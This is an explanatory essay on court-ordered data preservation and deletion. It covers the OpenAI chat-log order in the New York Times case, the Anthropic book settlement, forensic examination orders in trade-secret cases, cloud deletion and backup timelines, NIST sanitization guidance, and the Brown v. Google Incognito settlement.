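Preservation can also override deletion requests unrelated to any wrongdoing by the requester. In the copyright lawsuit that *The New York Times* and other publishers brought against OpenAI, the evidence includes users' conversations with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT's answers may reproduce news articles. In January 2025 the publishers told the court that OpenAI was deleting some of these conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to make OpenAI preserve everything, but asked whether it could set aside or anonymize the chats that users wanted deleted.

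By May 2025, OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve its output logs without an order. On May 13, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), Judge Wang directed it to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. The order applied only from then on, so it did not cover chats that OpenAI had already erased.

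OpenAI objected that it was keeping tens of billions of conversations anyway, so the deleted ones would add little. That would be a good argument if people deleted chats at random, but Wang had raised the case of a user who gets around the *Times*'s paywall with ChatGPT, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the evidence. If many users did this, a sample of the remaining chats would make copying look rarer than it was. On May 16 she refused to change the order but invited both sides to suggest how to test whether the deleted chats differed from the retained ones.

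Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's challenge to the preservation order on June 26. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they might be infringing copyright, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). That is plausible, but most people who delete chats presumably have other reasons, such as having discussed their health.

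The order prevented OpenAI from deleting users' chats as it had promised. The company normally erases a deleted chat from its systems within thirty days. Under the order, the chat still disappeared from the user's account, but OpenAI kept a copy. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order affected users of ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, as well as business customers who connected their own software to its models, except those with an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or the version for educational institutions.

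OpenAI put the copies in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. It still argued in its formal objection, *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al* (OpenAI, 2025), that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of people. *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reported that Wang had tried to calm such fears at a hearing in May, saying the order was "not forever" and the data would not become public.

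The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), an agreement filed in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York on October 9, ended OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats as of September 26, 2025. OpenAI still had to store what it had already set aside, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to about ninety website domains that the publishers had identified, wherever the users were.

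In an October 2025 update, OpenAI said the stored chats date from April to September 2025. They probably start in April because chats deleted that month were still within the thirty-day wait before erasure when the order arrived. OpenAI may therefore still have a copy, in sealed storage, of a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025, and the agreement sets no date for destroying it.

The agreement also did not change the parties' duties under Rule 37(e). In their July 2026 request for sanctions, the publishers accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. OpenAI, in turn, alleges in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the newspaper secretly deleted evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The court does not appear to have ruled on the publishers' request yet.

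### The pirated books in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors who sued over pirated books requires it to destroy the original files it downloaded from two pirate collections, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies that originate from them. Destroying the copies could be harder, because Judge Alsup had found that hundreds of engineers could access Anthropic's central library and that engineers had made further copies.

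Anthropic has thirty days to destroy the files, counted from the final judgment or from the end of any duty to preserve them for litigation, according to Ropes & Gray's *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025). In practice this has to mean whichever comes later, because otherwise the settlement could force Anthropic to destroy evidence in another case. Anthropic itself must then certify in writing to the authors' lawyers that it has destroyed the files and permanently removed them from its systems.

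The settlement does not require Anthropic to delete any model. According to Lieff Cabraser's *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a summary by one of the plaintiffs' law firms, Anthropic instead certifies that it did not use material from either collection in any commercial model. Press coverage has often blurred this point. For example, the headline of ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) refers to books "used to train the Claude chatbot". If the certification is true, deleting the commercial models would not remove anything taken from these two collections. But the certification does not cover research models that Anthropic never released, and outsiders cannot easily check it.

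The court gave final approval and entered judgment on July 20, 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*. Thirty days later was August 19. Mealey's *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic* (2026) reports that two groups of lawyers have appealed, challenging only the attorney fees.

These appeals could delay payments to authors, because the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) ties payment to an "Effective Date" that depends on when the appeals process ends. The appeals should not delay destruction of the files, because that deadline runs from the judgment itself. Another lawsuit could delay it, though, such as one by an author who opted out of the settlement, because Anthropic might have to keep the same files as evidence.

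By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report that Anthropic had destroyed the files or certified their destruction. It may still have met the deadline, because the certificate goes to the authors' lawyers, who may not have published it. An author who wants to know whether the pirated copy of their book is gone would probably have to ask those lawyers. The settlement covers 482,460 works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

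## How forensic examiners find and remove data under a court order

Anthropic has to find and destroy the pirated books itself. A court is less likely to trust someone accused of theft to do this, and can order them to hand their devices to a forensic examiner instead. Judge Lin's order against Xuechen Li, the former xAI engineer, set out such a process in some detail, but problems arose almost immediately.

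### The order against Li, clause by clause

The US District Court for the Northern District of California issued the order on September 2, 2025, five days after xAI sued. Li had three business days to hand over control of his personal devices and online accounts, including phones, computers, email and cloud storage. Examiners would then have up to fourteen days to "identify, remediate, and/or delete" xAI's confidential information. The schedule is tight for several devices and accounts, especially if the two sides disagree about which files belong to xAI.

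Li could buy new devices and open new accounts, as long as he moved nothing onto them from the old ones. He might have needed them for more than two weeks, because a separate clause, which had no fourteen-day limit, barred him from logging in to the old ones.

By the same deadline, Li had to return any paper copies and list every personal device, account and location where xAI's information "is or has been stored, maintained, or accessed". The words "has been" cover devices he no longer had, such as a USB drive he had since thrown away. But he could have argued that "personal" excluded a friend's laptop.

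Li also had to supply his passwords, encryption keys and whatever he used for multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. An examiner with only the password may be unable to get in. If Li said he had forgotten a password, he had to help xAI reset it.

The order barred Li from possessing or deleting xAI's information, so the only way to obey was to hand it over. The ban on deletion also covered emails, text messages and the "forensic remnants" of deleted files. Those remnants may be the only evidence that an earlier copy existed.

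Besides the ban on working for competitors, Li could not discuss generative AI with competitors' staff, suppliers or customers until xAI confirmed deletion. Read literally, that included anyone with a ChatGPT subscription. The order set no deadline for xAI to confirm deletion and no standard for deciding when deletion was complete. Li's main protection was that the order would expire on October 7 unless the judge or the parties extended it.

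The order did not name an examiner, specify who would pay, or require anyone to make a forensic image before deleting files.

Judge Lin planned for two legal objections. One was attorney-client privilege, which normally lets a client keep conversations with a lawyer from the other side. If Li objected on this ground, he had to list what he was withholding and provide the rest in another way. The judge gave the example of having a third party image the devices and hand over redacted copies.

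The other objection was based on the right against self-incrimination in the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution. Li had one day to identify the parts of the order he would refuse to follow on this ground. Judge Lin saw no apparent Fifth Amendment issue with the bans on using files, deleting them and working for competitors. That makes sense, because leaving a laptop alone discloses nothing, while signing a list of where the stolen files are would come close to confessing. Companies cannot invoke this right, so it mainly obstructs orders against individuals.

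### What happened after the order

The day before xAI sued Li, FBI agents searched his home, car and hotel room and seized three phones, several computers, notebooks and a flash drive, according to court filings summarized by Beck Reed Riden. Li therefore could not hand over much of what an examiner would have wanted. At the September 2 hearing, his lawyer told the judge that some terms could require access to the seized electronics, Bloomberg Law reported.

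Li refused to say which devices and accounts he had used. His lawyers argued that the answers could give prosecutors a "link in the chain" of evidence against him. On September 9, Judge Lin ruled that Li had to attend a deposition and respond to xAI's requests, but could invoke the Fifth Amendment question by question. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties.

Neither measure helps much to locate files. In a civil case, a court can hold a person's silence against them, which might help xAI win damages but won't reveal a forgotten cloud account. Third parties can supply some of the missing information, but federal law generally stops a cloud provider from giving an account's contents to a private litigant without the user's consent. xAI could probably get records about an account more easily than the files in it.

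OpenAI withdrew Li's job offer, and the court scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for December 2, 2025. There appears to be no public report of how that hearing ended, of a completed examination, or of xAI confirming deletion. *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Claims Journal, June 2026) reported that xAI's separate suit against Li was continuing and that he denied wrongdoing. *AI secrets* (heise online) reported that the FBI investigation was also still open. If the FBI still has the devices, any xAI files on them still exist, and nobody in the civil case can delete them.

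### How the examiner searches

An examiner who receives the devices first disconnects each one from the internet to stop its contents from changing. Otherwise, if someone deletes a file from one device, the cloud service may delete it from the others before the examiner has copied them. The examiner then images each device and copies each cloud account separately. Cloud services can save space by keeping a file's contents online and only its name on the laptop, so an image of the laptop may list a file without containing it.

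The examiner then needs a list of target files. The company that owns the data usually supplies it, working from its own records of what the person downloaded, so any gaps or errors in those records carry over to the list. The company can provide hashes instead of the files, which keeps its secrets from the other side. Someone also has to remove open-source files from the list, because a company's code normally includes them and their hashes would match files on many programmers' laptops.

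No single search is enough, because each one looks for a different kind of similarity.

| Search | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Exact copies, even if someone has renamed them | Files that someone has edited or converted to another format, and files inside a locked archive |
| File name | Files with the same name, and often traces of ones that are gone | Renamed files |
| Keyword | Project names, unusual terms and other distinctive words | Scans and screenshots, unless software first converts them to text, and documents without the chosen words |
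| Near-duplicate text | Edited versions that still share long passages | Summaries, translations and thorough rewrites |

Hash matching can fail for trivial reasons. Git, the standard tool for managing source code, can change the invisible characters at the ends of lines when it copies files onto a Windows computer. Each changed file then has a new hash, even though the code looks the same.

A common way to find near-duplicates is to split each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words. Software then scores two documents by dividing the number of runs they share by the number of distinct runs across both. A 1,000-word document has 996 runs. If someone changes one word in the middle, five runs change and 991 stay the same, so the score is 991 divided by 1,001, or 99%. But if someone changes every fifth word, the two versions share no runs, so the score is zero.

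Pasting causes a different problem. Suppose someone copies 200 words from that document into a 10,000-word report. The two documents share 196 runs out of 10,796, which is under 2%, so the examiner would probably never look at the match. In this case, a better measure is how much of the original appears in the report, which is about 20% and high enough to notice.

Summaries are even harder to find, because an engineer who asks a chatbot to summarize a secret design can keep its substance in a file that shares no sentence with the original. Newer search tools compare meaning instead of wording and can find some of these files, but they also find many legitimate documents on the same subject. A person then has to judge whether each file contains the company's secret or the engineer's general knowledge.

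Shared mistakes can help an examiner identify copied source code, even if someone has renamed and rearranged it, although this takes an expert who knows the original well. Beck Reed Riden cite *Autodesk v. ZWCAD*, in which a California court let a trade secret claim proceed in 2015 on allegations that the two companies' products had identical quirks and bugs. Autodesk said that only wholesale copying could explain them.

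### How files spread through iCloud and OneDrive

Examiners have to look beyond the devices that a person hands over, because the files may have been transferred elsewhere. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2025) shows how easily this happens. The plaintiff, SRM-Kodiak America, which makes large snow blowers, accused its former president, Scott Pilling, of using its designs and prices to build a competing business.

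Pilling had synchronized files from his work laptop to a personal iCloud account, including folders of engineering and pricing information. He also used a personal OneDrive account that could transfer files from the work laptop to his other devices. These services upload a saved file and make it available on every device signed in to the account, so someone can end up with company files on a home computer without deciding to copy them there.

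Pilling said that the chief executive had let him copy the files because he needed them while traveling and SRM had no remote access system. SRM's IT manager contradicted him. Even if Pilling is right and the copying was innocent at first, an examiner would have had to trace the same copies.

A forensic analysis found that the OneDrive account had once held SRM's confidential information. The files were gone by April 2023, and the judge could not tell who had removed them or whether Pilling had kept copies elsewhere. An examiner who inspected only the live account after they were removed would not have found them.

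Windows usually records the make and serial number of each USB drive that someone plugs in, and often the date. The examiner can then ask for the drive with that serial number. Windows doesn't normally keep a list of the files copied to the drive, but shortcuts to recently opened files can reveal some of their names. In the SRM case, a former accounting employee had a USB device with what appeared to be a backup of the company's entire shared network.

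The case also shows how a computer can treat two copies of the same drawing as different. Pilling gave a parts supplier some old Kodiak drawings after removing the Kodiak name. The versions he later showed the court were grainy photocopies with punched holes. The supplier produced clean versions of the same drawings and said it had received them from Pilling. SRM said these appeared to be original digital files. A hash search for the digital files would have missed scans of the photocopies, and a keyword search for "Kodiak" could have missed both sets, although someone who knew the drawings could have matched them in seconds.

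### Agreeing on the list and removing the files

After searching, the examiner gives both sides' lawyers a list of proposed deletions, usually with each file's name, location, dates and hash. The person whose devices were searched can object that a file is personal or never belonged to the company. The examiner cannot resolve some of these disputes, so a judge must rule on them or the two sides must agree. For example, Pilling said SRM had abandoned the old drawings in a warehouse it did not own, while SRM said it would not have abandoned designs it had just paid millions for.

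Ordinary deletion often leaves a file's contents on the drive until other data overwrites them. Overwriting a single file is unreliable on modern solid-state drives, because the drive may write the new data elsewhere and leave the old version in place. It can be simpler to copy the files the person is allowed to keep to a new drive, then wipe or destroy the old one.

In cloud accounts, the examiner also has to empty the trash and remove earlier versions of files. Git repositories store a project's history, so if someone deletes a file from the current version, anyone with access can still recover it from an older one.

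The examiner then searches everything again to check whether the removal worked. The same search won't find an edited copy that it missed the first time, so adding new file names and phrases found during the work helps. Reconnecting the devices one at a time is also sensible, in case one that nobody cleaned copies the files back into a shared account.

The final report should list what the examiner searched, which methods they used, what they removed and what they could not open. For example, if the examiner could not unlock a drive, the statement that they "found no further copies" would be true but misleading unless the report also listed that drive as unopened.

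### Who controls the process

The plaintiff's own examiner can usually start quickly and has easy access to people who know the missing files. Using that examiner works well when the equipment also belongs to the plaintiff. SRM analyzed the laptop it had given Pilling and found a spreadsheet called "Business Ideas.xlsx", with a column headed "Employee Poach" that listed SRM staff. The search posed little risk to anyone else's privacy because SRM owned the laptop.

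Giving one side's examiner access to the other side's personal devices is harder to justify. SRM wanted the defendants to identify every storage device they had used since January 2021. It also wanted them to image every device on which they had ever done business related to commercial snow removal equipment, and to certify that they had complied. The Idaho judge found that SRM was likely to win its case but refused all these requests as too broad.

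The judge told SRM to use discovery, the ordinary process in which each side demands evidence from the other and can object to excessive requests. SRM had admitted that it wanted to avoid the limits of discovery so that it could quarantine and recover its information. The judge refused to allow an "unlimited fishing expedition" into the defendants' personal and professional files. He barred the defendants from using SRM's information, including as a "starting point" for their own designs, and told them to make every reasonable effort to get back what they had shared.

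Judge Lin had ordered much of what the Idaho judge refused, but the cases differ in ways that probably matter. xAI wanted access to the devices and accounts of one man, Li, whose lawyer had conceded that there would be a restraining order. xAI also said Li had admitted the theft in writing, according to Bloomberg Law. SRM had sued 13 defendants and waited almost eight months before asking for an injunction, which makes it harder to argue that ordinary discovery is too slow.

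A neutral examiner avoids some of these problems. Valeo, a car parts supplier, sued the chip company Nvidia over source code that a former Valeo engineer had allegedly stored on his devices. The companies agreed on a protocol, which the judge entered as an order in November 2024. They would split the cost of a third-party examination equally, and the examiner would identify source code on the devices. Valeo would review that code and make any relevant code available for inspection.

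This order of work suits a trade secret case because Nvidia cannot look through everything the examiner finds. But it also lets Valeo decide first what is relevant, so Nvidia has to trust Valeo's review to some extent. The protocol was for gathering evidence, but an examiner could use much the same arrangement to draw up a deletion list.

The process was slow even with a neutral examiner. German authorities held the devices, and eight months later the examination still had not happened. Valeo, whose secrets were supposedly on the devices, now opposed the examination, arguing that it would delay the trial. In its *Order Granting NVIDIA's Motion to Enforce Stipulated Forensic Protocol* (2025), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held both companies to their agreement, but warned of a "significant possibility" that neither could use the results because they had not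 cooperated in time. A deletion order that relies on a neutral examiner therefore needs a start date, and preferably a rule for what happens if one side stalls.

A court can also make the defendants remove the data themselves and let the plaintiff check the result. Moement, which makes scheduling software for pet groomers, persuaded a jury in May 2025 that Chunliang Lin and a rival company, Groomore, had misused its source code. In its July *Order re Plaintiff's Motion for Permanent Injunction*, the US District Court for the Central District of California announced terms requiring the defendants to identify, quarantine and destroy the material. Moement could then audit each defendant's systems and records once, at the defendants' expense.

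Judge Wesley Hsu had found Lin's testimony not credible where it conflicted with that of Moement's witnesses. Because the judge disbelieved Lin about taking the code, it was sensible to add an audit rather than rely entirely on his word that he had destroyed it.

The injunction covers confidential information "copied or derived from, in whole or in part" the original code, so the auditor should look for rewritten versions as well as exact copies. A single audit can miss a hidden copy, which someone could bring back once the audit is over. The order came after a trial, more than three years after Moement sued. A court would probably be slower to give a company this much access to a rival before proof of liability.

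A neutral examiner seems the best choice for most early orders against individuals, with the plaintiff's experts helping to build the target list. An audit fits better after a verdict, or where a company's systems are too large for an outsider to clean.

### Objections on privacy, privilege and cost

A phone can contain years of family messages, medical records and photos unrelated to the case. Judge Lin limited the search to devices and accounts that Li had created or accessed since he started working for xAI. That excludes an old laptop he had stopped using before then, but not a personal email account that he opened years earlier and still uses.

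A better safeguard is to limit what the examiner does with the data. Software can compare hashes without anyone reading the files, so an order can allow that search immediately and require permission for anything more intrusive. The order can also limit keyword searches to agreed terms and dates. However, hash comparison is the easiest of these searches to defeat.

These limits depend on the examiner obeying them. In an unrelated Texas lawsuit, a court ordered an examiner in May 2026 to hold data from a woman's iPhone securely and not to search it without both sides' signatures or a court order. Her lawyers allege in *Davis v. Cooprider et al Plaintiffs Motion for Protective Order* (2026) that the examiner wrote a report on the phone anyway and gave it to her opponent's legal team. A court could reduce this risk by having the examiner encrypt the copied data and give the only key to someone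 else until the search is authorized.

Privileged messages need a separate review. Usually the examiner sends the search results to the device owner's lawyer, who removes privileged items before the other side sees anything. The lawyer must list the removed items so that the other side can challenge the list and a judge can inspect disputed items. The review is especially important in a case like Li's, where someone under criminal investigation may have emails to a defense lawyer in the same account as the disputed files. Listing the emails instead of handing them over protects their contents, but a fourteen-day limit leaves barely enough time for the review.

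The cost depends heavily on how many files people have to read, since computers do the exact matching. Valeo and Nvidia agreed to pay half each, which gives both sides a reason to keep the search narrow. In Moement's case, Judge Hsu ordered the defendants to pay because the jury had found that they broke the law. Moement may not be able to collect the money, since Groomore had filed for bankruptcy before the trial and the jury had already found Lin liable for $184,846 in losses and $387,216 in unjust gains.

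## How deletion works in company and cloud systems

When a court or regulator orders a company to delete data, the data usually sits on servers in several places, many of which the company rents and has never seen. This makes it harder for a forensic examiner to inspect than data on an engineer's laptop. The company's software has also been copying the data for years, to keep the service fast and to survive breakdowns. Engineers can honestly report that they have "deleted" a record while most of these copies still exist.

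### Following one record

Suppose an online shop has to delete everything it holds about one customer. Her record starts in the production database, which runs the website. In many shops, the delete button only marks the record as hidden from the website and leaves it in the database. Even after a real delete command, the old contents often remain until something overwrites them, as on a laptop. Google Cloud, Google's business of renting out storage and computing, explains in an account of its deletion process that its systems clean up at intervals because rewriting a huge table to overwrite deleted entries takes a lot of computing.

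Other systems hold further copies, and a deletion in the production database reaches only some of them.

| Where the copy is | What "delete" usually does there | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Production database | Hides the record or labels its space as free | The full record, until someone purges it or new data overwrites it |
| Replicas (live duplicates that share the work or take over in a failure) | Repeats the deletion, usually within seconds | A copy on any replica that is offline or runs behind on purpose |
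| Caches (temporary copies that speed up the site) | Often nothing | Pages with her details, for minutes or days |
| Search index | Hides her from the results | Her details, until software rebuilds that part of the index |
| Analytics warehouse (a second database for reports) | Nothing, unless the company has built a way to pass deletions on | Her orders, and often earlier versions of whole tables |
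| Backups | Nothing | Everything, until the backup expires |
| Exports | Nothing | Spreadsheets on laptops, in email and in shared folders |
| Vendors' copies | Nothing, until the company asks | Whatever the vendor holds, and the vendor's own backups |
| Feature store (prepared inputs for machine-learning models) | Nothing, unless its entries are linked to her customer number | Figures computed from her behavior, and saved training sets |

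Data in databases, replicas, caches and search indexes is fairly easy to delete because the company's engineers know where these systems are. Exported files are much harder because probably nobody kept a list of them. For example, an analyst may have saved a spreadsheet of customers two years ago, emailed it to a colleague and then left the company.

Even an honest search of a warehouse for the customer's name can find nothing, because companies often replace names there with code numbers. Anyone with the list that matches codes to names can still identify her. The feature store might record that she returns 40% of what she buys. That figure is derived work product, so if an order mentions only "personal data collected from users", the shop could argue that the order doesn't cover it. Changing a model that the shop has already trained on her data takes methods that are not in the table.

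The order of deletion also matters. If engineers delete a record from the warehouse before the production database, an overnight job may copy it back. Restoring an old backup can bring back many deleted records at once. A careful company therefore keeps a list of what it has deleted and repeats those deletions after every restoration. The list has to identify the customer, but her customer number should be enough.

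Vendors add layers of storage that the shop may not know about. Instaclustr, which runs databases for other businesses, keeps backups for seven days, so a customer's deleted data can be restored during that time. It stores the backups with Google, which added its own recovery period for deleted data in 2024. Instaclustr switched that feature off as unnecessary. Otherwise, data could have remained in Google's storage after the seven days, and a shop that had read only Instaclustr's backup policy would have given the wrong deletion date.

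### Soft deletion and old versions

Soft deletion hides deleted data but keeps it recoverable for a set period, in case someone deleted it by mistake. According to Google Cloud's *Soft delete*, the feature is on by default for stored files and lasts seven days, during which the customer can restore a file but cannot permanently delete it. Customers can choose any period from 7 to 90 days or turn the feature off. A company facing a short deadline should therefore change the setting before it deletes anything.

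Versioned storage keeps old versions of files, much as Git does, and it keeps them indefinitely unless someone sets a time limit. A simple delete command only adds a marker that hides the file, and anyone with the right permissions can remove that marker. To delete the file itself, an engineer has to remove every version or set a rule that expires old ones.

### How long backups last

Backups are the last copies to disappear. A backup usually captures a whole system at one moment, including every customer's records, so removing one of them could mean restoring the backup, editing it and saving it again. Most companies wait for the backup to expire instead.

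Google Cloud deletes data in stages that can take about six months in total. Google aims to mark data for deletion within 24 hours of a request, and a recovery period of up to 30 days may follow. Deletion from active systems, meaning the servers in everyday use, generally takes about two months from the request, which normally allows for two major rounds of cleanup. Backups expire within six months. Google commits only to the overall maximum of about 180 days, so a customer shouldn't swear that its data was gone from active systems after two months.

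The best-known deletion periods at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft apply to closed accounts rather than single records. Under their 2025 terms, AWS kept the contents of a closed account for 90 days in case the customer wanted to reopen it. Microsoft gave departing business customers 90 days to retrieve their data, then had up to 90 more to delete it, for a maximum of 180 days, the same as Google's limit. These terms change, and individual services have their own recovery periods, so anyone drafting an order should use the figures in the current contract.

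These periods don't cover backups that the customer makes itself. If the shop copies its database to rented storage every night and keeps the copies for seven years, the provider will store them for that long. The provider's deletion period starts only when the shop asks it to delete the copies.

### Destroying the key instead of the data

Cryptographic erasure avoids much of this waiting. If a company stores data only in encrypted form, it can destroy the key and leave the scrambled data in place. This can take a fraction of a second, however large the disk, and also works on backups that are hard to edit. Google uses it for files in its Cloud Storage service.

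To delete one customer this way, the shop needs a separate key for each customer, because destroying a key shared by the whole database would delete everyone. Destroying one customer's key makes that customer's data unreadable in every backup at once and doesn't affect other customers. A common type of key is 32 bytes long, so a million of them take up only about 32 megabytes.

The method fails if any copy of the key survives, and companies copy keys for the same reasons they copy data. Suppose the shop backs up its keys every night along with its database and keeps both backups for 180 days. After it destroys the live key, anyone who restores the two backups together can still read the record until the last backup of the key expires. The shop needs to store its keys separately and delete their backups much sooner.

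Destroying the key also fails to delete the data if an unencrypted copy exists, such as a spreadsheet someone exported or a search index that stores the customer's address as plain text.

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), the US government's main guidance on the subject, advises against relying on cryptographic erasure if a device held sensitive data before encryption was turned on, unless the device was wiped first. Readable fragments of the old data may remain. The guidance is the same if nobody knows whether the device held such data, which must be common with older systems.

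### The NIST guidance

The guidance is Special Publication 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Chandramouli and Hibbard completed the current version, Revision 2, in September 2025, replacing one from 2014. "Sanitization" means making data on a storage device infeasible to recover "for a given level of effort". The July 2025 draft of Revision 2 divides sanitization into three methods.

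- Clear protects against simple attempts at recovery. It usually means overwriting all the storage a user can reach, or a factory reset where the device allows nothing better.
- Purge makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, but may leave the device usable. It includes special erase commands built into the drive, and cryptographic erasure.
- Destroy also makes recovery infeasible and leaves a device that can never store data again. Burning and melting qualify.

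Clearing a drive can leave behind a lot of data that purging would remove. The draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage, of which the user can reach 900. The drive moves data in and out of the remaining 124, so a user who overwrites all 900 may still leave customer records behind. People used to overwrite disks as many as 39 times, but the draft calls for purging or destroying the disk instead, because repeated overwriting adds little protection.

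According to the draft, cryptographic erasure "may be the only viable option" for cloud storage. Cloud systems spread copies of a customer's data over many disks, sometimes in several data centers, and move them automatically when equipment fails, so the customer cannot tell which disks hold its data. Those disks probably hold other customers' data too, so the provider could hardly let one customer wipe or shred them.

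The customer therefore depends on what the provider does and reports. Google says it tracks every disk by barcode, overwrites retired disks with zeros, checks that no data remains, and crushes or shreds any disk it cannot erase. Independent auditors typically test a sample of such controls over a period of months. Their reports are decent evidence that a provider generally handles disks properly, but auditors do not check whether a particular shop's customer record has been deleted.

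Shredding, one of these measures, looks weaker under the newer guidance. The 2025 draft warns against it except for the least sensitive data, because even a small fragment of a modern disk can hold a lot of data. Google published its description in May 2024, when the older revision applied. Google encrypts stored data, so a fragment should be unreadable without the key, and the practical risk is probably small.

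A customer that controls its own encryption keys can destroy them without waiting for the provider, although it still has to trust the provider not to have kept the keys or a readable copy of the data. NIST (2025) says the final revision clarifies when keys managed outside the storage device are potentially acceptable for this purpose. The revision leaves most other technical detail to outside standards, chiefly one from the engineering association IEEE. Suhler (2024) listed a separate IEEE guide to sanitizing cloud storage among the projects then under way.

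The draft distinguishes verification, which is checking that the erasure ran properly, from validation, which is checking that it was good enough for the data concerned. If a shredder finishes without an error but leaves pieces 50% larger than the organization allows, the job passes verification and fails validation. Under the draft, nobody has to read samples of the disk after clearing or purging unless the organization's own rules require it. It is normally enough to look for errors and check the tool's completion status, which a cloud customer receives as a message from the provider.

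The draft of SP 800-88 assumes that an organization can already identify where its information is, and doesn't cover how to find it. It also warns that an organization that loses track of its equipment can show from its records that it sanitized particular devices, but not that it sanitized all of them. A company can therefore follow SP 800-88 and still breach a deletion order if a spreadsheet containing the data remains in someone's email.

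### A 30-day order and a 180-day backup

Suppose an order gives the online shop 30 days to delete the customer's record and swear that it has done so. The shop spends ten days finding the copies. Its storage keeps soft-deleted data for 30 days, and its backups expire after 180 days.

| Day | What happens | Who can still get the record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The order arrives | Anyone with ordinary access |
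| 10 | Engineers delete the record from live systems | Administrators, by undoing the deletion or restoring a backup |
| 30 | The sworn statement is due | The same administrators |
| 40 | Soft deletion ends | Administrators who restore a backup |
| 220 | The last backup containing the record expires | Nobody, if the shop found every copy |

The last backup expires on day 220 rather than day 190 because backup software often copies soft-deleted data, so a backup from day 40 could still contain the record. Working faster would not have solved the shop's problem. Even if it had deleted the record within an hour of receiving the order, soft deletion would have lasted until day 30 and the backups until day 210.

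On day 30 the shop cannot truthfully swear that it has "permanently deleted all copies". It could swear to something like this:

> On day 10 we deleted the customer's record from our production database, replicas, search index, warehouse and feature store. Two administrators can still restore it until day 40. Backups will contain it until day 220. We have forbidden anyone to restore it, and if we have to restore a whole system in an emergency, we will delete the record again before using that system. Our email vendor says it has deleted the record from its live systems and that its backups expire on day 75. We searched shared folders for exported copies but did not search employees' personal devices.

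This is far more useful than an unqualified assurance, because the other side can ask about the personal devices and schedule a follow-up for day 220.

The court could have written a better order by asking about retention periods before setting a deadline. It could then have given the shop 30 days to delete the record from live systems, and required it to switch off soft deletion first where the provider allows that. For backups, it could have banned any use of the record until the last backup expired, and required a second sworn statement soon afterward. Without that statement, nobody outside the shop would learn whether the backups had expired on time or an engineer had kept them longer.

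Sometimes 220 days is too long, such as when the data includes intimate pictures. A court could then order the shop to destroy the keys for that data, if it has separate ones, or to destroy its backups early. Destroying backups early might leave the shop unable to recover from a ransomware attack for a while, and could destroy evidence that a legal hold requires it to keep. The shop should therefore delete the record and make new backups before it destroys the old ones.

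### Private browsing records in *Brown v. Google*

The same problems appear in a lawsuit over Incognito, Google Chrome's private browsing mode. Five users sued in June 2020, accusing Google of collecting data about what people did in that mode. The two sides settled shortly before trial. Mao and colleagues (2024) say in *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* that Google must delete or alter billions of records.

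The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for $217.6 million in fees, according to Law360's *Brown et al v. Google LLC et al*, so they had reason to make the settlement sound impressive. Google supported the settlement but disagreed with how the lawyers characterized the facts and the law.

The settlement lists particular logs, which are running records of activity on Google's systems. Google had argued that it could not pick out the private browsing in them, which made up around 3% of the data. The settlement gets around this by covering every entry that might include private browsing, whoever the user was. Google must delete much of this data outright. Elsewhere it can keep entries but must remove details that could identify people:

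- It must cut out part of each IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and make the description of the user's browser more general. A Google document said that the two together could identify a person "with high probability".
- It must shorten web addresses to the name of the site, so that the log no longer shows which page someone read.
- It must delete a field that it had used to detect Incognito browsing, along with four labels that marked browsing as private.

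Altering the data lets Google keep statistics about traffic, but it protects people less than deletion would. A shortened address hides which article someone read on a newspaper's site, but if a whole site is about living with HIV, its name alone may reveal nearly as much as the full address. Fortune (2024) quoted a privacy lawyer, Austin Chambers, as saying that the terms prevent companies from "profiting off of that data". His claim seems too strong, since the motion describes no duty to delete products that Google had already improved with the logs.

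The deletion duty applies to data more than nine months old. It starts when the court approves the settlement or 275 days after Google changes its privacy disclosures, whichever is later. Nine months is about 275 days, so the cut-off was meant to fall roughly when the new disclosures began. Google was due to finish those changes by March 31, 2024. If it finished on that date, the duty could start no earlier than December 31, 2024.

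Approval has taken much longer. In July 2024, 185 Chrome users tried to join the case to appeal an earlier ruling on damages. By March 2025, the original plaintiffs were complaining that this had delayed the changes they had won, according to MLex's *Google 'Incognito' plaintiffs ask Ninth Circuit to affirm order denying intervention* (2025). The appeals court ruled against the 185 users in April 2026. In that ruling, *Brown v. Salcido*, Lee (2026) still called the settlement "proposed" and noted that there was no final judgment. There appears to be no public report of approval since, and unless approval went unreported, Google's duty to delete the records has not begun, more than two years after the press reported it.

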